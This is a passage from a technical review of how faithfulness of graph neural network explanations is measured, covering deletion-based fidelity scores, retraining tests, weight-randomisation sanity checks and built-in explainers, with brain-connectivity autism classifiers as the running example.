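Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that Fid+ also doesn't penalise an explanation for including irrelevant edges, however many there are, because deleting them doesn't change the classifier's output. Deleting each edge with a fixed probability has the same weakness, so they propose deleting a fixed number of edges from every explanation instead.

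Suppose an explanation has two relevant edges. The table gives the chance that a test deletes at least one of them.

| Explanation | Each edge deleted with probability 0.3 | Exactly three edges deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 relevant, 8 irrelevant edges | 51% | 53% |
| 2 relevant, 28 irrelevant edges | 51% | 19% |

Azzolin and colleagues tried this on GSAT, a GNN that produces its own explanations. As the explanations grew from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the score based on random deletion rose from 18 to 21, while the fixed-number score fell from 54 to 34.

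Azzolin and colleagues show that if a GNN is injective, meaning that it never gives two different graphs the same internal representation, the only strictly faithful explanation of a whole-graph prediction is the whole graph. Every edge affects the output a little, so an explanation that leaves any out cannot score perfectly. A useful explanation has to ignore effects below some chosen size.

### When the model has a backup

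If either of two communities is enough for a prediction, as in the earlier OR example, each has a perfect Fid− of 0, but its Fid+ is also 0, so its characterization score is 0.

An explanation that names one of these communities correctly identifies something the model uses. Its Fid+ of 0 is also correct, because removing that community doesn't change the prediction while the other is present. But the score doesn't show that the model ignores the community. Removing both would give a Fid+ of 1, but a researcher has to think of testing them as a pair.

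### Graphs the model has never seen

Both tests assume that the model's output for an altered graph shows what the model uses to classify the original. This may be false if the altered graph is unlike anything in the training data, a problem known as distribution shift.

For example, suppose a model computes

x_R − 2 · ReLU(0.5 − x_P),

where x_R and x_P are the average connectivity of communities R and P. In every real scan, x_P is between 0.6 and 1, so the second term is zero and the output is simply x_R. For a scan with x_R = 0.7 and x_P = 0.8, setting R to zero lowers the output from 0.7 to 0. Setting P to zero lowers it to −0.3. P therefore looks more important than R, although it has never affected a real prediction. Training couldn't have removed the second term, because no training scan comes near the values where it matters.

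Brain graphs are especially prone to this problem. Madani and colleagues' graphs all have about 1,334 edges. If the edges are spread evenly, deleting a community of 12 regions removes about 263 of them, while isolating the same community leaves at most 66. Both leave the graph with an edge count the model never saw in training, but isolation removes far more edges, so Fid− is probably the less reliable of the two scores here.

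The same happens with molecules. In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) discuss MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. The chemical group that supposedly determines the label has only two edges, and no molecule in the dataset is that small. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) found that a model trained on MUTAG classified such fragments of toxic molecules as non-toxic. Its internal representations of the fragments were also closer to those of non-toxic molecules than to those of toxic ones.

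Amara and colleagues also scored three baselines that don't use the model. Truth gives full importance to the edges that supposedly determine the label, Inverse gives it to all the other edges, and Random assigns importance by chance. On a score equivalent to 1 − Fid−, Truth scored only about 0.5 on all but one dataset. Inverse came first on graphs made from handwritten digits, and Random came first on a synthetic dataset.

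The paper attributes these results to distribution shift, but the size of the explanations may explain some of them, because the model was run on each baseline's full explanation. In the digit graphs, Truth covers 23.5% of the edges, so Inverse covers the other 76.5%, and keeping that much of a graph makes it easy to preserve the prediction. Random's explanation is also large, since it gives some weight to almost every edge.

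### Removing and retraining

ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues developed for image classifiers, avoids the distribution shift by training a new model on the altered inputs. Researchers remove the top-scoring features from every training and test image, then measure the new model's accuracy. If accuracy falls, the removed features contained information that the remaining features lack.

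ROAR's result describes the data more directly than it describes the original model. Suppose the model uses region A and ignores region B, and the two always have equal values. Removing A would ruin the original model's predictions, but a new model trained without A would learn to use B and do just as well. A and B would therefore look equally unimportant under ROAR. An explanation can also do well in this test without any connection to a model. Removing one of Lanciano and colleagues' contrast subgraphs might well lower a retrained classifier's accuracy, even though they found it without using a classifier.

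A fall in accuracy is still indirect evidence about the original model. If that model had ignored everything in the removed part, a new model could have matched its accuracy by learning the same rule. So unless the new training went worse, a fall means the original model relied on something that was removed. Removing a suppressor would also cause a fall, as in the earlier two-feature example. If accuracy does not fall, the test shows much less, because the original model may have relied heavily on features that a new model can replace.

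Removing regions can leak information. If an explainer always highlights region A in autistic people and region B in controls, the location of the gap reveals the diagnosis. A retrained model could then be perfectly accurate, and ROAR would wrongly treat the removed regions as unimportant. Zheng and colleagues also object to the amount of computation, since every explainer needs its own retrained models.

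### GInX-Eval

Amara and colleagues adapted this approach to graphs. Their procedure, GInX-Eval, removes the top 10% of edges according to an explainer, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%. At each level it continues training the original GNN on the reduced graphs, for up to 200 passes through the data, and records

GInX(t) = 1 − accuracy on test graphs without the top fraction t of edges.

A second score, EdgeRank, measures whether the explainer put the most informative edges first:

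EdgeRank = Σ over t = 0, 0.1, ..., 0.8 of (1 − t) · [ GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t) ].

A rise of 0.3 in the error rate adds 0.3 to EdgeRank if it comes with the first 10% of edges, but only 0.06 if it comes between 80% and 90%.

Amara and colleagues tested the procedure on 2,000 synthetic graphs, each containing either small house-shaped patterns or grids. These patterns determine the label and make up 6.5% of the edges.

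| Baseline | Accuracy without further training | Accuracy with further training |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Falls | Falls sharply after 10% of edges are removed |
| Random | Falls | Starts to fall after 20% |
| Inverse | Falls | Does not fall |

The Inverse row is good evidence of distribution shift. Removing edges unrelated to the label made the original model less accurate, and further training restored its accuracy.

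The method separates the baselines less well on real data. Across four real-world datasets, removing up to 90% of edges raised the error rate by at most 30%, and on the digit graphs by about 0.01. On MUTAG, removing half the edges at random lowered accuracy from 91% to 85%. Amara and colleagues suggest that many edges are redundant.

Random did about as much damage as Truth on every dataset except the one whose label depends on whether a molecule contains a benzene ring. They attribute this partly to random removal also hitting some informative edges. If 30% of edges are removed at random, a ring of five edges loses at least one 83% of the time. Comparisons at high levels of removal also mean little for Truth. On MUTAG it covers only 3.9% of the edges, so nearly everything removed after that is arbitrary.

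GradCAM and Integrated Gradients, which use the model's sensitivities to its input, did no better than Random. Neither did Occlusion, which removes one part at a time. GNNExplainer and three other explainers did about as well as Random and Truth. Under the ordinary faithfulness score, the order was reversed, with the gradient-based methods and Occlusion always ahead of GNNExplainer. (Amara and colleagues are inconsistent about two more explainers, RCExplainer and PGExplainer, which they place below Random in one passage and describe as performing well in another.)

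Amara and colleagues conclude that the gradient-based methods are uninformative and shouldn't be used. But these methods could still be faithful to the original model. Occlusion could correctly identify the edges the original model relied on and still score badly if further training teaches the model to use other edges.

Their experiments also show that setting an edge's weight to zero may not remove it. Accuracy fell by around 0.1 when they deleted the edges, but by only around 0.01 when they set the weights to zero. In one common type of GNN layer, the message along an edge is ReLU(neighbour's values + a transformed edge weight). A weight of zero leaves the neighbour's values in the message, so information still passes between the two regions.

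### Removing less at a time

Robust fidelity keeps the original model and makes smaller changes to the graph. For Fid+, Zheng and colleagues remove each edge of the explanation with a probability of 0.1. For Fid−, they keep the whole explanation and remove each of the other edges with the same probability. They repeat this 50 times and average the results. A probability of 1 would give the ordinary Fid+ and Fid−, while a probability of 0 would leave the graph unchanged, so every explanation would score 0.

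To test the new scores, Zheng and colleagues started with the pattern that supposedly determines the label and made worse and worse explanations by dropping its edges and adding others. Fid+ should fall as an explanation gets further from the pattern, so the ideal rank correlation is −1. These are the results for whole-graph classification with GCN and GIN, two common GNN designs:

| Model and dataset | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ |
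|---|---|---|
| GCN, synthetic patterns | −0.92 | −1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 |
| GIN, synthetic patterns | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The improvement is large for GCN on MUTAG, where ordinary Fid+ was almost useless. But on one node-classification task, both scores had a correlation of +1.00 for GIN, meaning they ranked in exactly the wrong order. The test also assumes that each model relies on the pattern that determines the label.

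Robust fidelity doesn't solve the other two problems, and it makes the problem of backups worse. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the whole graph still gets the best possible scores. To see the problem with backups, suppose a model needs at least one of two edges, and the explanation correctly includes both. Ordinary Fid+ is 1, but if each edge is removed with probability 0.1, robust Fid+ is only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, because the output changes only when both edges are removed. If the model needed both edges, robust Fid+ would be 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A brain community whose connections largely repeat one another could therefore score close to zero even if the model depended on it completely.

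F-Fidelity, the successor to robust fidelity, first fine-tunes the model on inputs with random parts removed, so that it learns to handle incomplete inputs. The test then removes no more of an input than was removed during fine-tuning. Because the removals in fine-tuning are random, they can't leak the label, as removals in ROAR can, and the same fine-tuned model can be used to test every explainer. But the fine-tuned model is still different from the original model that the explanations were meant to explain.

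Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity on images, time series and text, but not on graphs. They added increasing amounts of noise to an explanation and checked whether each score fell. For GradCAM explanations of one image classifier, the correlation between the Fid+ ranking and the correct order (again ideally −1) was 0.81 for ordinary deletion, 0.99 for ROAR, 0.20 for robust fidelity and −0.60 for F-Fidelity. Ordinary deletion and ROAR ranked the noisier explanations higher. On another image dataset, robust fidelity and F-Fidelity both reached −1.00. These comparisons assume that the original explanation was good, since adding noise to a bad one wouldn't necessarily make it worse.

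### Filling the gap

Another option is to replace the rest of the graph instead of deleting it. RDT-Fidelity, from *BAGEL* (2022), measures sufficiency by keeping the explanation's features, repeatedly filling in the others with random values, and counting how often the prediction stays the same.

Suppose a model predicts autism when x_A + x_B is above 1, and a scan has x_A = 0.9 and x_B = 0.6. If we replace the missing value with zero, neither region is sufficient on its own. If we instead draw it uniformly from 0 to 1, the prediction stays the same 90% of the time when we keep only A and 60% of the time when we keep only B. These percentages are more informative than finding both regions insufficient, but the method is a form of marginal filling and has the same risk of creating impossible inputs. In Madani and colleagues' graphs, the correlation between two regions appears in both regions'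 lists of features, so filling in one list at random makes it inconsistent with the other.

RDT-Fidelity changes features and leaves the edges in place, so it can't test whether the model relies on the edges. For explanations made only of nodes or edges, *BAGEL* uses versions of Fid+ and Fid− instead, and argues that no single measure of faithfulness suits every dataset and explanation.

Azzolin and colleagues use more realistic replacements. To measure sufficiency, they keep the explanation, replace its surroundings with those of an explanation from another graph in the dataset, and remove some edges at random. If the prediction stays the same, the explanation is sufficient across different realistic backgrounds and not just on its own. For brain graphs, the edges between the explanation and its new surroundings would be a problem, because they would join regions from two people's brains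 that were never recorded together.

### Do the metrics agree?

Azzolin and colleagues show that the common faithfulness metrics follow one template. Each changes the graph in a particular way and measures how much the output changes. Fid− deletes everything outside the explanation. The probability of sufficiency, which *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) borrows from causal inference, multiplies features by their importance scores and measures how often the prediction stays the same. Another metric sets the features outside the explanation to zero and compares the probabilities of all classes before and after.

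They prove that two metrics of this kind can disagree as much as their scales allow, depending on the model and the graph. They also compared two ways of measuring sufficiency on three GNNs that produce their own explanations:

| Model | Replacing surroundings and removing edges | Removing edges only |
|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 ± 3 | 82 ± 3 |
| GSAT | 78 ± 1 | 84 ± 2 |
| CIGA | 65 ± 7 | 73 ± 6 |

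LECI comes first by one measure and GSAT by the other, but the differences between them are about as large as the variation between training runs. The results are no clearer on graphs from a different distribution, where CIGA comes first by the first measure (85 ± 9) and LECI by the second (88 ± 6). The proof shows that large disagreements are possible, but this experiment doesn't show that they are common. The reversal that Amara and colleagues found between gradient-based explainers and GNNExplainer is stronger evidence that the choice of metric matters in practice.

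Agreement between metrics wouldn't be enough either. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reports that most faithfulness metrics can fail to detect explanations unrelated to how a model reaches its predictions. The study covered GNNs that produce their own explanations, so the result may not apply to separate explainers.

### Choosing a test

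Much of the disagreement is expected because the metrics measure different things.

| Question | Suitable test | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does this model need the sub-network? | Fid+, compared with random sets of equal size | Misses a sub-network that has a backup |
| Is the sub-network enough for this model? | Fid− with realistic or random replacements | Unrealistic combinations of old and new parts |
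| Does minor damage to the sub-network matter? | Robust fidelity | Near zero when edges repeat one another |
| Does the explanation contain padding? | Deleting a fixed number of edges | Depends on the number chosen |
| Does the sub-network hold information that the rest lacks? | ROAR or GInX-Eval | Describes a new model |

A developer auditing an autism classifier should therefore test the original model, while a neuroscientist who wants to know whether a community holds information about autism that other regions lack should retrain it without that community. The two results are most useful together. If removing the community changes the original model's predictions more than removing matched random sets does, but a retrained model is just as accurate without it, the original model probably relied on the community even though it could have used other regions instead. A high importance score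 would then be right about the classifier, but it wouldn't mean that the community holds information about autism that other regions lack.

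## Does the explanation depend on what the model learned?

Deletion and isolation change the input and leave the model unchanged. Researchers can also keep the input, destroy what the model learned, and explain the prediction again. If the scores stay the same, they don't depend on training.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this kind and tried them on image classifiers. The weight test replaces trained weights with random numbers. In one version, they randomised the layers in turn, from the output layer down, until the whole network was random. In another, they randomised only one layer. After each change, they explained the same image again and compared the new explanation with the original.

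For the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network of the same design until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. Such a network can only memorise, and its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. They then compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the true labels.

They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores, and calculated it with and without the scores' signs. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch using their means, variances and covariance. Finally, they correlated the maps' histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in an image.

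| Explainer | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the output's sensitivity to each input value) | Changes | Changes |
| GradCAM | Changes | Changes |
| Guided Backpropagation (a gradient that drops negative values at each ReLU) | Hardly changes | Changes, but still marks most of the object |
| Integrated Gradients, and gradient times input | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |

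The last row shows how the input can affect an explanation. Suppose three regions have activities of 9, 3 and 1, and a linear model gives each a weight of either 1 or −1. Gradient times input multiplies each activity by its weight, so the absolute scores are 9, 3 and 1 for every choice of weights. A trained model and a random one therefore agree perfectly when signs are ignored, but their signed scores have a rank correlation that averages zero over random choices of weights. A brain study that reported only absolute importance could therefore rank strongly connected regions first even for an untrained model.

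Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the explanation regardless of the model's weights. They report that conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text, which is a reason to test explainers on graphs rather than assume the results above apply to them.

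An explanation of an untrained model can be meaningful. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a random network still computes something, which an explanation may describe. The explanation only needs to change when the model changes.

A network that memorises individual scans may rely on some of the same regions as one that recognises autism, which complicates the label test. The test also takes more work. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) calls it extremely time-consuming, since training on shuffled labels is slow and needs its own settings. This is probably less of an obstacle for a few hundred brain graphs than for a million photographs.

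### Why a good explanation can fail

Some researchers have used the weight test to rank explainers, preferring those whose explanations change most. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue against this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They compared the weight test with a deletion test on 1,000 photographs, in which they replaced the highest-scoring patches with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation did poorly on the weight test but clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on the deletion test. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer.

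One reason is that noise scores well on the weight test. If two maps have the same means and variances, SSIM is roughly their correlation, so two unrelated maps score about zero. An explainer that drew its scores at random, without using the model, would therefore look extremely sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage on this test.

Another reason is that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't use a region, the output can't depend on it, whatever the upper layers' weights are. A faithful explanation should therefore give that region zero importance both before and after randomisation. Regions with large activity also tend to stay influential. If one region's activity is ten times another's, and both get random weights from the same normal distribution centred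 on zero, the less active region makes the larger contribution only 6% of the time.

Some networks also have skip connections, which copy values past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs and LRP explanations stayed correlated with the original ones. The model had barely changed, so a faithful explanation shouldn't have changed much.

The same problem may explain an odd result in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020), which randomized only the last layer. The rank correlation between explanations before and after randomization was 0.49 for deleting one feature at a time, 0.30 for the gradient and 0.11 for SHAP. Deletion scores come directly from the model's outputs, so they are unlikely to depend on the model least. They may have changed least because the lower layers kept their trained weights. SHAP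 usually estimates its scores by sampling, and sampling noise would lower its correlation.

An explainer can also fail for numerical reasons. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier and found that the explanations from one of its own methods hardly changed. It attributes this to values growing so large during the backward pass that the last layers made little difference. It cites Binder and colleagues' criticism of the randomisation test and uses the test only as a complementary check.

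Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations. They think randomising the parameters can show whether the weights affect an explanation at all, but that a larger change in the explanation doesn't mean the explainer is better. That seems right. Randomising every layer avoids some of the problem with partial randomisation, but a graph classifier's input graph stays the same, and that alone can be enough to preserve a ranking.

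### A ranking that comes only from the graph

Consider a GNN with K layers, no ReLU, and an output that adds up the final values of all nodes. Because every step is linear, we can combine the weights of all layers into one list w:

output = sum over nodes of P^K · X · w.

Each row of X contains one node's features. P is the propagation matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the amount that node i takes from node j in each layer. The gradient-times-input score of node i, added up over its features, is

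score of i = cᵢ · (xᵢ · w),

where xᵢ contains the node's features and cᵢ is the sum of column i of P^K. The column sum measures how much of node i's starting value reaches the output, and it depends only on the graph. If all nodes have identical features, xᵢ · w is the same for all of them, and node i's share of the total score is cᵢ divided by the sum of all the column sums. Training has no effect on the shares (unless x · w is exactly zero, when every score is zero).

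In a star graph, for example, one central node has edges to four leaves. In a single layer, each node adds its own value to its neighbours' values. The centre's value reaches all five nodes and each leaf's value reaches two, itself and the centre, so the column sums are 5 for the centre and 2 for each leaf, which total 13. The centre therefore gets 5/13 of the score and each leaf gets 2/13, whatever the weights.

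The exact shares depend on how nodes combine values:

| Rule | Centre | Each leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, one layer | 38% | 15% |
| Sum, two layers | 32% | 17% |
| Average, one layer | 44% | 14% |
| Dividing each message by the square roots of both nodes' degrees, one layer | 31% | 17% |

Degrees in the last row include each node's connection to itself. Averaging increases the centre's advantage here because each leaf's only neighbour is the centre, so half of its new value comes from there.

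An untrained model would give the same ranking as a trained one, so this explanation would fail the weight test completely. It is still faithful, because the model can distinguish the star's nodes only by position. If x · w is 1, the output is 13. Setting the centre's features to zero lowers it to 8, and setting a leaf's features to zero lowers it to 11, so the drops are 5 and 2, exactly the scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that an attribution which does not change substantially under this test "is not explaining the model", which is too strong for the star. But the explanation is equally true of every model with this design, so it can't show what a particular one learned.

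In real classifiers, the learned weights can change how regions rank. The update formula given at the start has separate weights, so a region's score is proportional to W₁ plus W₂ times its number of neighbours. If the model learned W₁ = 1 and W₂ = −0.2, the centre would score 0.2 and each leaf 0.8, which reverses the ranking. The weights can also affect the ranking when regions have different features. In the original one-layer model, a leaf with xᵢ · w = 3 would score 6, while a centre with xᵢ · w = 1 would score 5. Brain regions usually do have different features, but the factor cᵢ still favours well-connected regions.

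Adding ReLU doesn't necessarily remove this effect. *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (2018) defines one node's influence on another as the total sensitivity of the second node's final values to the first node's starting values. It relates this influence to a random walk that, at each step, is as likely to stay put as to move to any given neighbour. *BANGS* (2024) derives that, in expectation, influence over L layers of a ReLU network is proportional to the probability of getting from one node to the other in L steps. On the star, one step of this walk gives the 44% and 14% in the table. Over many steps, the walk's visits to each node become proportional to its number of neighbours plus one, which again gives 5/13 and 2/13.

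The derivation assumes that every path through the network is equally likely to be active. Training can make this assumption false by causing some ReLUs to respond only to certain regions. The random walk therefore describes an untrained model's average behavior better than a trained model's behavior on a particular scan.

Symmetry in the graph can also determine part of an explanation. If an explainer had to return the two most important nodes of the star, it would choose the centre and one leaf, although all four leaves have the same score. *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) studies the corresponding problem for edges. It computes, without using a model, which explanation sizes force an explainer to split a set of equivalent edges, including some and leaving out others. On one synthetic benchmark, Integrated Gradients made no splits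 at sizes where they were avoidable. GNNExplainer split equivalent edges at every size tested, because its learned mask can give them different scores. Brain graphs should rarely have this problem, since hardly any two regions have interchangeable connections.

### Tests on graph models

*Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adapts the weight test to graphs by calculating the rank correlation between the edge scores of a trained GNN and those of an untrained one. It also calculates the absolute correlation between the scores for one class and those for another. This second comparison doesn't work for many explainers of two-class autism classifiers. When the probability of autism rises by 0.1, the probability of the other class falls by 0.1. Deletion, gradient and Shapley scores therefore only change sign between the classes, and their absolute correlation is 1 even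 if the explanation is perfect.

In *Towards Explanation for Unsupervised Graph-Level Representation Learning*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that training changed which edges their explainer selected for Infograph, a GNN that learns to represent whole graphs without labels. Each graph consisted of a random base with a small pattern attached, such as a five-node house. The explainer looks for edges that keep as much information as possible about the model's representation while discarding the rest of the graph. Before training, it mostly selected edges in the base. After training, it selected edges in the houses. Zheng and colleagues suggest that random weights favour central nodes, which are in the base, as the random-walk argument would predict.

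The evidence is only a handful of pictured examples. The base usually contains most of the edges in graphs of this kind, so most randomly chosen edges would fall there too. The pictures may also be clearer than the typical case, because across the dataset the five highest-scoring edges covered only 27% of the pattern's edges on average, even for the trained model. Infograph never received labels, so the shift from the base to the houses shows that the explanation depends on training, but can't show that the explanation depends on the categories.

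Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful weight test in *GNN-VIEW*, using a GNN that predicts weather variables such as temperature and rainfall from two earlier states of the atmosphere. They randomised all its weights with five different seeds, then compared the random models' explanations with the trained model's and with one another. For a forecast of Hurricane Laura, the random models' explanations resembled one another more than they resembled the trained model's. *GNN-VIEW* reports the same pattern for 50 randomly chosen predictions and for the 50 with the largest errors.

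Comparing random models with one another partly answers Binder and colleagues' objection. If an explainer produced only noise, both comparisons would give a correlation near zero, so the trained model would not stand out. Lucatelli and colleagues used Pearson's correlation for the maps because most scores were close to zero, and ranking them would have made the maps look more alike than they were.

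They then tested the scores by deleting inputs. Deleting those with the highest Integrated Gradients scores changed the forecasts more than deleting inputs at random or in order of size, which is good evidence that the scores identified inputs the model relied on and not just large ones. They never deleted the most recent value of the predicted quantity at the predicted location, because a skip connection copies it straight to the output and any ranking that put it first would have looked faithful. But they did not compare the scores with node degree, and the model forecasts weather on a grid instead of classifying graphs, so we can't assume the same result for a brain classifier.

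Random explanations are another useful comparison. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, tested seven explainers alongside two that assigned scores at random. They kept the top 25% of features or edges, made small changes to the input, and measured how far the model's predictions moved when it received only the selected parts. These are the results for predicting the category of a node, using random edges and three edge-scoring explainers, where lower is better:

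| Explainer | Credit default | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.020 | 0.431 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.021 | 0.430 |
| PGExplainer | 0.028 | 0.338 |
| GraphMASK | 0.012 | 0.586 |

GNNExplainer scored well, at 0.021, but random edges did just as well. Agarwal and colleagues say that random edges had the best score on most of their datasets, though not on these two. They also found that random baselines did at least as well as the explainers when the task was classifying whole graphs. This doesn't prove that the explainers are uninformative. On the credit data, the model may use edges so little that almost any quarter of them preserves the prediction, in which case the test can't distinguish a good explanation from a random one.

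Random edges are also a weak baseline for an explainer that favours hubs. *ExPath* (2025), which looks for pathways in biological networks, adds two baselines that use the graph without the node features. One is personalised PageRank, which ranks nodes by how often they are visited by a random walk that keeps returning to chosen starting points. The other is the smallest set of nodes such that every node outside the set neighbours at least one node in it. If an explainer of a brain classifier did no better than these baselines in a deletion test, there would be little reason to credit its success to anything the model had learned about autism.

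### Controls for a brain study

A study that scores brain communities could run the weight test with several trained models and several random ones. Agreement between trained models matters because each may have learned something different. In idealised form, the correlations would be:

| Where the scores come from | Same model explained twice | Two trained models | Two random models | Trained and random |
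|---|---|---|---|---|
| The graph's shape alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise in the explainer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accidents of each model's weights | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What training reliably finds | 1 | High | Varies | Low |

Without the first two columns, we couldn't distinguish noise or accidental weights from an explanation that reflects training.

Shuffling the labels helps show whether the scores depend on the diagnosis. Researchers could train 99 models, each on a different shuffle, and count how many give a community at least as large a share of the importance as the model trained on the true labels does. If four of them do, the chance of a share that high without a real link to the diagnosis is about (4 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 5%. When scans come from many sites, shuffling the labels within each site is better. Otherwise, a community's share could be unusually high in the model trained on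 the true labels because that model had learned which sites scanned more autistic people.

Integrated Gradients scores closely followed degree in the cancer network that Higgins and colleagues studied, so degree is worth comparing separately. Suppose the scores from a trained model and a random model have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with degree. Degree alone would produce a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so it accounts for nearly all of their similarity. A model may rely on hubs, so a high correlation with degree isn't necessarily an error. But if the correlation is just as high for random models, training can't be the reason for it.

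For communities, researchers should also check whether size and average degree already predict the ranking, since total scores favour large communities.

Rewiring graphs can show whether the importance scores depend on which regions connect to which. To rewire a graph, researchers pick two edges, such as A–B and C–D, and replace them with A–D and C–B, provided neither new edge already exists. After many swaps, each region has the same number of neighbours as before, but most of them are different. If the scores hardly change, they probably depend more on the number of neighbours or the regions' own features than on particular connections. Rewiring only the graphs being explained would give the model unfamiliar inputs, so it is worth also training a second model on rewired graphs. In Madani and colleagues' data, the second model could still do well, because each region's features include its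 correlations with every other region.

Even a score that depends on particular edges may not reflect autism. In *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023) show that GNNs tend to use edges even when ignoring them would give better predictions. They prove that a GNN may fail to learn to ignore irrelevant edges even with unlimited data. An explanation that highlighted those edges would correctly show what the model uses but would mislead readers about autism.

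They found this problem milder in regular graphs, where every node has the same number of neighbours. In the linear model above, every column sum cᵢ is then equal, so no region scores higher because of its position. Researchers could train another classifier on regular graphs and explain it in the same way. If the default mode network still ranked first, its number of edges could not be the reason.

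## Do models with built-in explanations avoid the problem?

The explainers discussed so far mostly analyse a classifier after training. A self-explainable GNN instead produces an explanation as part of every prediction. It has two parts: a selector e, which picks a subgraph from the input graph G, and a classifier g, which computes the prediction from that subgraph:

f(G) = g(e(G)).

The selector gives every node or edge a score between 0 and 1, and the highest-scoring ones form the explanation. Training adjusts both parts together. In a model called SMGNN, for example, it minimises

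prediction error + β · (sum of edge scores) / (number of edges),

where a larger β produces smaller explanations.

A built-in explanation should be faithful by construction if the classifier receives only the selected subgraph, because nothing outside that subgraph can then directly affect the prediction. There is also no separate explainer to add its own bias, and distribution shift should be less of a problem because the classifier trained on partial graphs. But the selectors in the brain classifiers below don't remove everything outside the explanation, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

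### Built-in explanations for brain graphs

One common design uses a pooling layer, which scores each region from its current values, keeps the highest-scoring regions and drops the rest. Researchers then interpret each score as a measure of that region's importance.

Other models use attention. In *BrainHGT* (2026), Ma, Zhang and colleagues trained one on 1,009 people from ABIDE, with 200 regions per scan. Its first stage lets each region draw on information from every other region, and half of its attention calculations favour regions close together in the graph. The second stage assigns the regions to eight communities, which the model uses to make its prediction. Accuracy was 71.3% with the community stage and 65.0% without it.

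Ma and colleagues claim that this design ensures "a transparent decision-making process". As evidence, they show that the learned communities closely match a standard atlas of functional networks. However, this match is partly built in, because the model multiplies each region's similarity to a community by the region's overlap with the corresponding network in that atlas. Suppose a region's similarities to three communities are 1, 3 and 2, and its overlaps with the corresponding networks are 0.2, 0 and 0. The products are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the region goes mainly to the first community, even though its features are most similar to the second.

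The assignment weights don't measure importance either. Each region's weights add up to 1 across the eight communities, so they show which communities a region joins but not how much that region matters to the prediction.

Ma and colleagues also subtracted the average attention between communities in controls from that in autistic people. They describe the differences as hyper-connectivity and hypo-connectivity, and cite earlier studies that agree. But an attention weight is a quantity inside the model, not a correlation between two brain signals. Ma and colleagues do not report testing whether removing the highlighted communities from a scan changes the prediction.

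In *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Connectome-Based Brain Disorder Analysis*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2022) avoid attention weights, which they describe as problematic explanations. Their method, IBGNN, trains a classifier, then learns one edge mask for everyone in the dataset. They train the mask to preserve the classifier's predictions while keeping few edges. They then apply the mask to the scans and continue training the classifier, so the explanation starts out post hoc and later becomes part of the model.

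The claim that the mask identifies meaningful biomarkers is based on accuracy and agreement with earlier research. Applying the mask raised accuracy from 82.1% to 84.3% for HIV infection (70 people) and from 73.2% to 76.3% for bipolar disorder (97 people). The standard deviations across test folds were 11 to 13 points, so these gains are weak evidence that the mask found the right edges.

Sharing a mask makes sense if people with the same disorder have similar brain networks, and it prevents the explanation from following noise in one scan. But Cui and colleagues also compare masked graphs from patients and controls, and interpret missing connections in the patients' graphs as signs of disease. Both groups have the same mask, so any difference between their masked graphs must come from the scans rather than the mask. For example, a mask value of 0.5 on an edge reduces a correlation of 0.8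 in a control to 0.4, and a correlation of 0.2 in a patient to 0.1.

### Information from outside the explanation

Soft scores are one way for unselected parts to reach the classifier. Suppose a brain graph has 1,334 edges, and the explanation is the 100 highest-scoring ones. If those edges score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the selected edges have a total weight of 90 and the unselected edges 123, so most of the weight that reaches the classifier is outside the explanation. In some models, such as GSAT, training pushes the scores of unimportant edges towards a chosen value that can be above zero, so some of this leakage is deliberate.

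IBGNN can also pass information along an edge that the mask has hidden, because its messages include the regions' values as well as the edge weight. The GNN layer described earlier has the same problem.

A selected region's features can also contain information about unselected regions. In Madani and colleagues' graphs, each region's features are its correlations with all 116 regions. If a pooling layer kept 12 regions, the explanation would show the 66 correlations among them, but their features would include 1,314 different correlations. Message passing before the selection also adds information from neighbouring regions to each region's features, so a region could get a high score entirely because of a neighbour that the pooling layer drops. BrainHGT has the same problem, because it passes information between regions before assigning them to communities.

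### Selectors that pass on the answer

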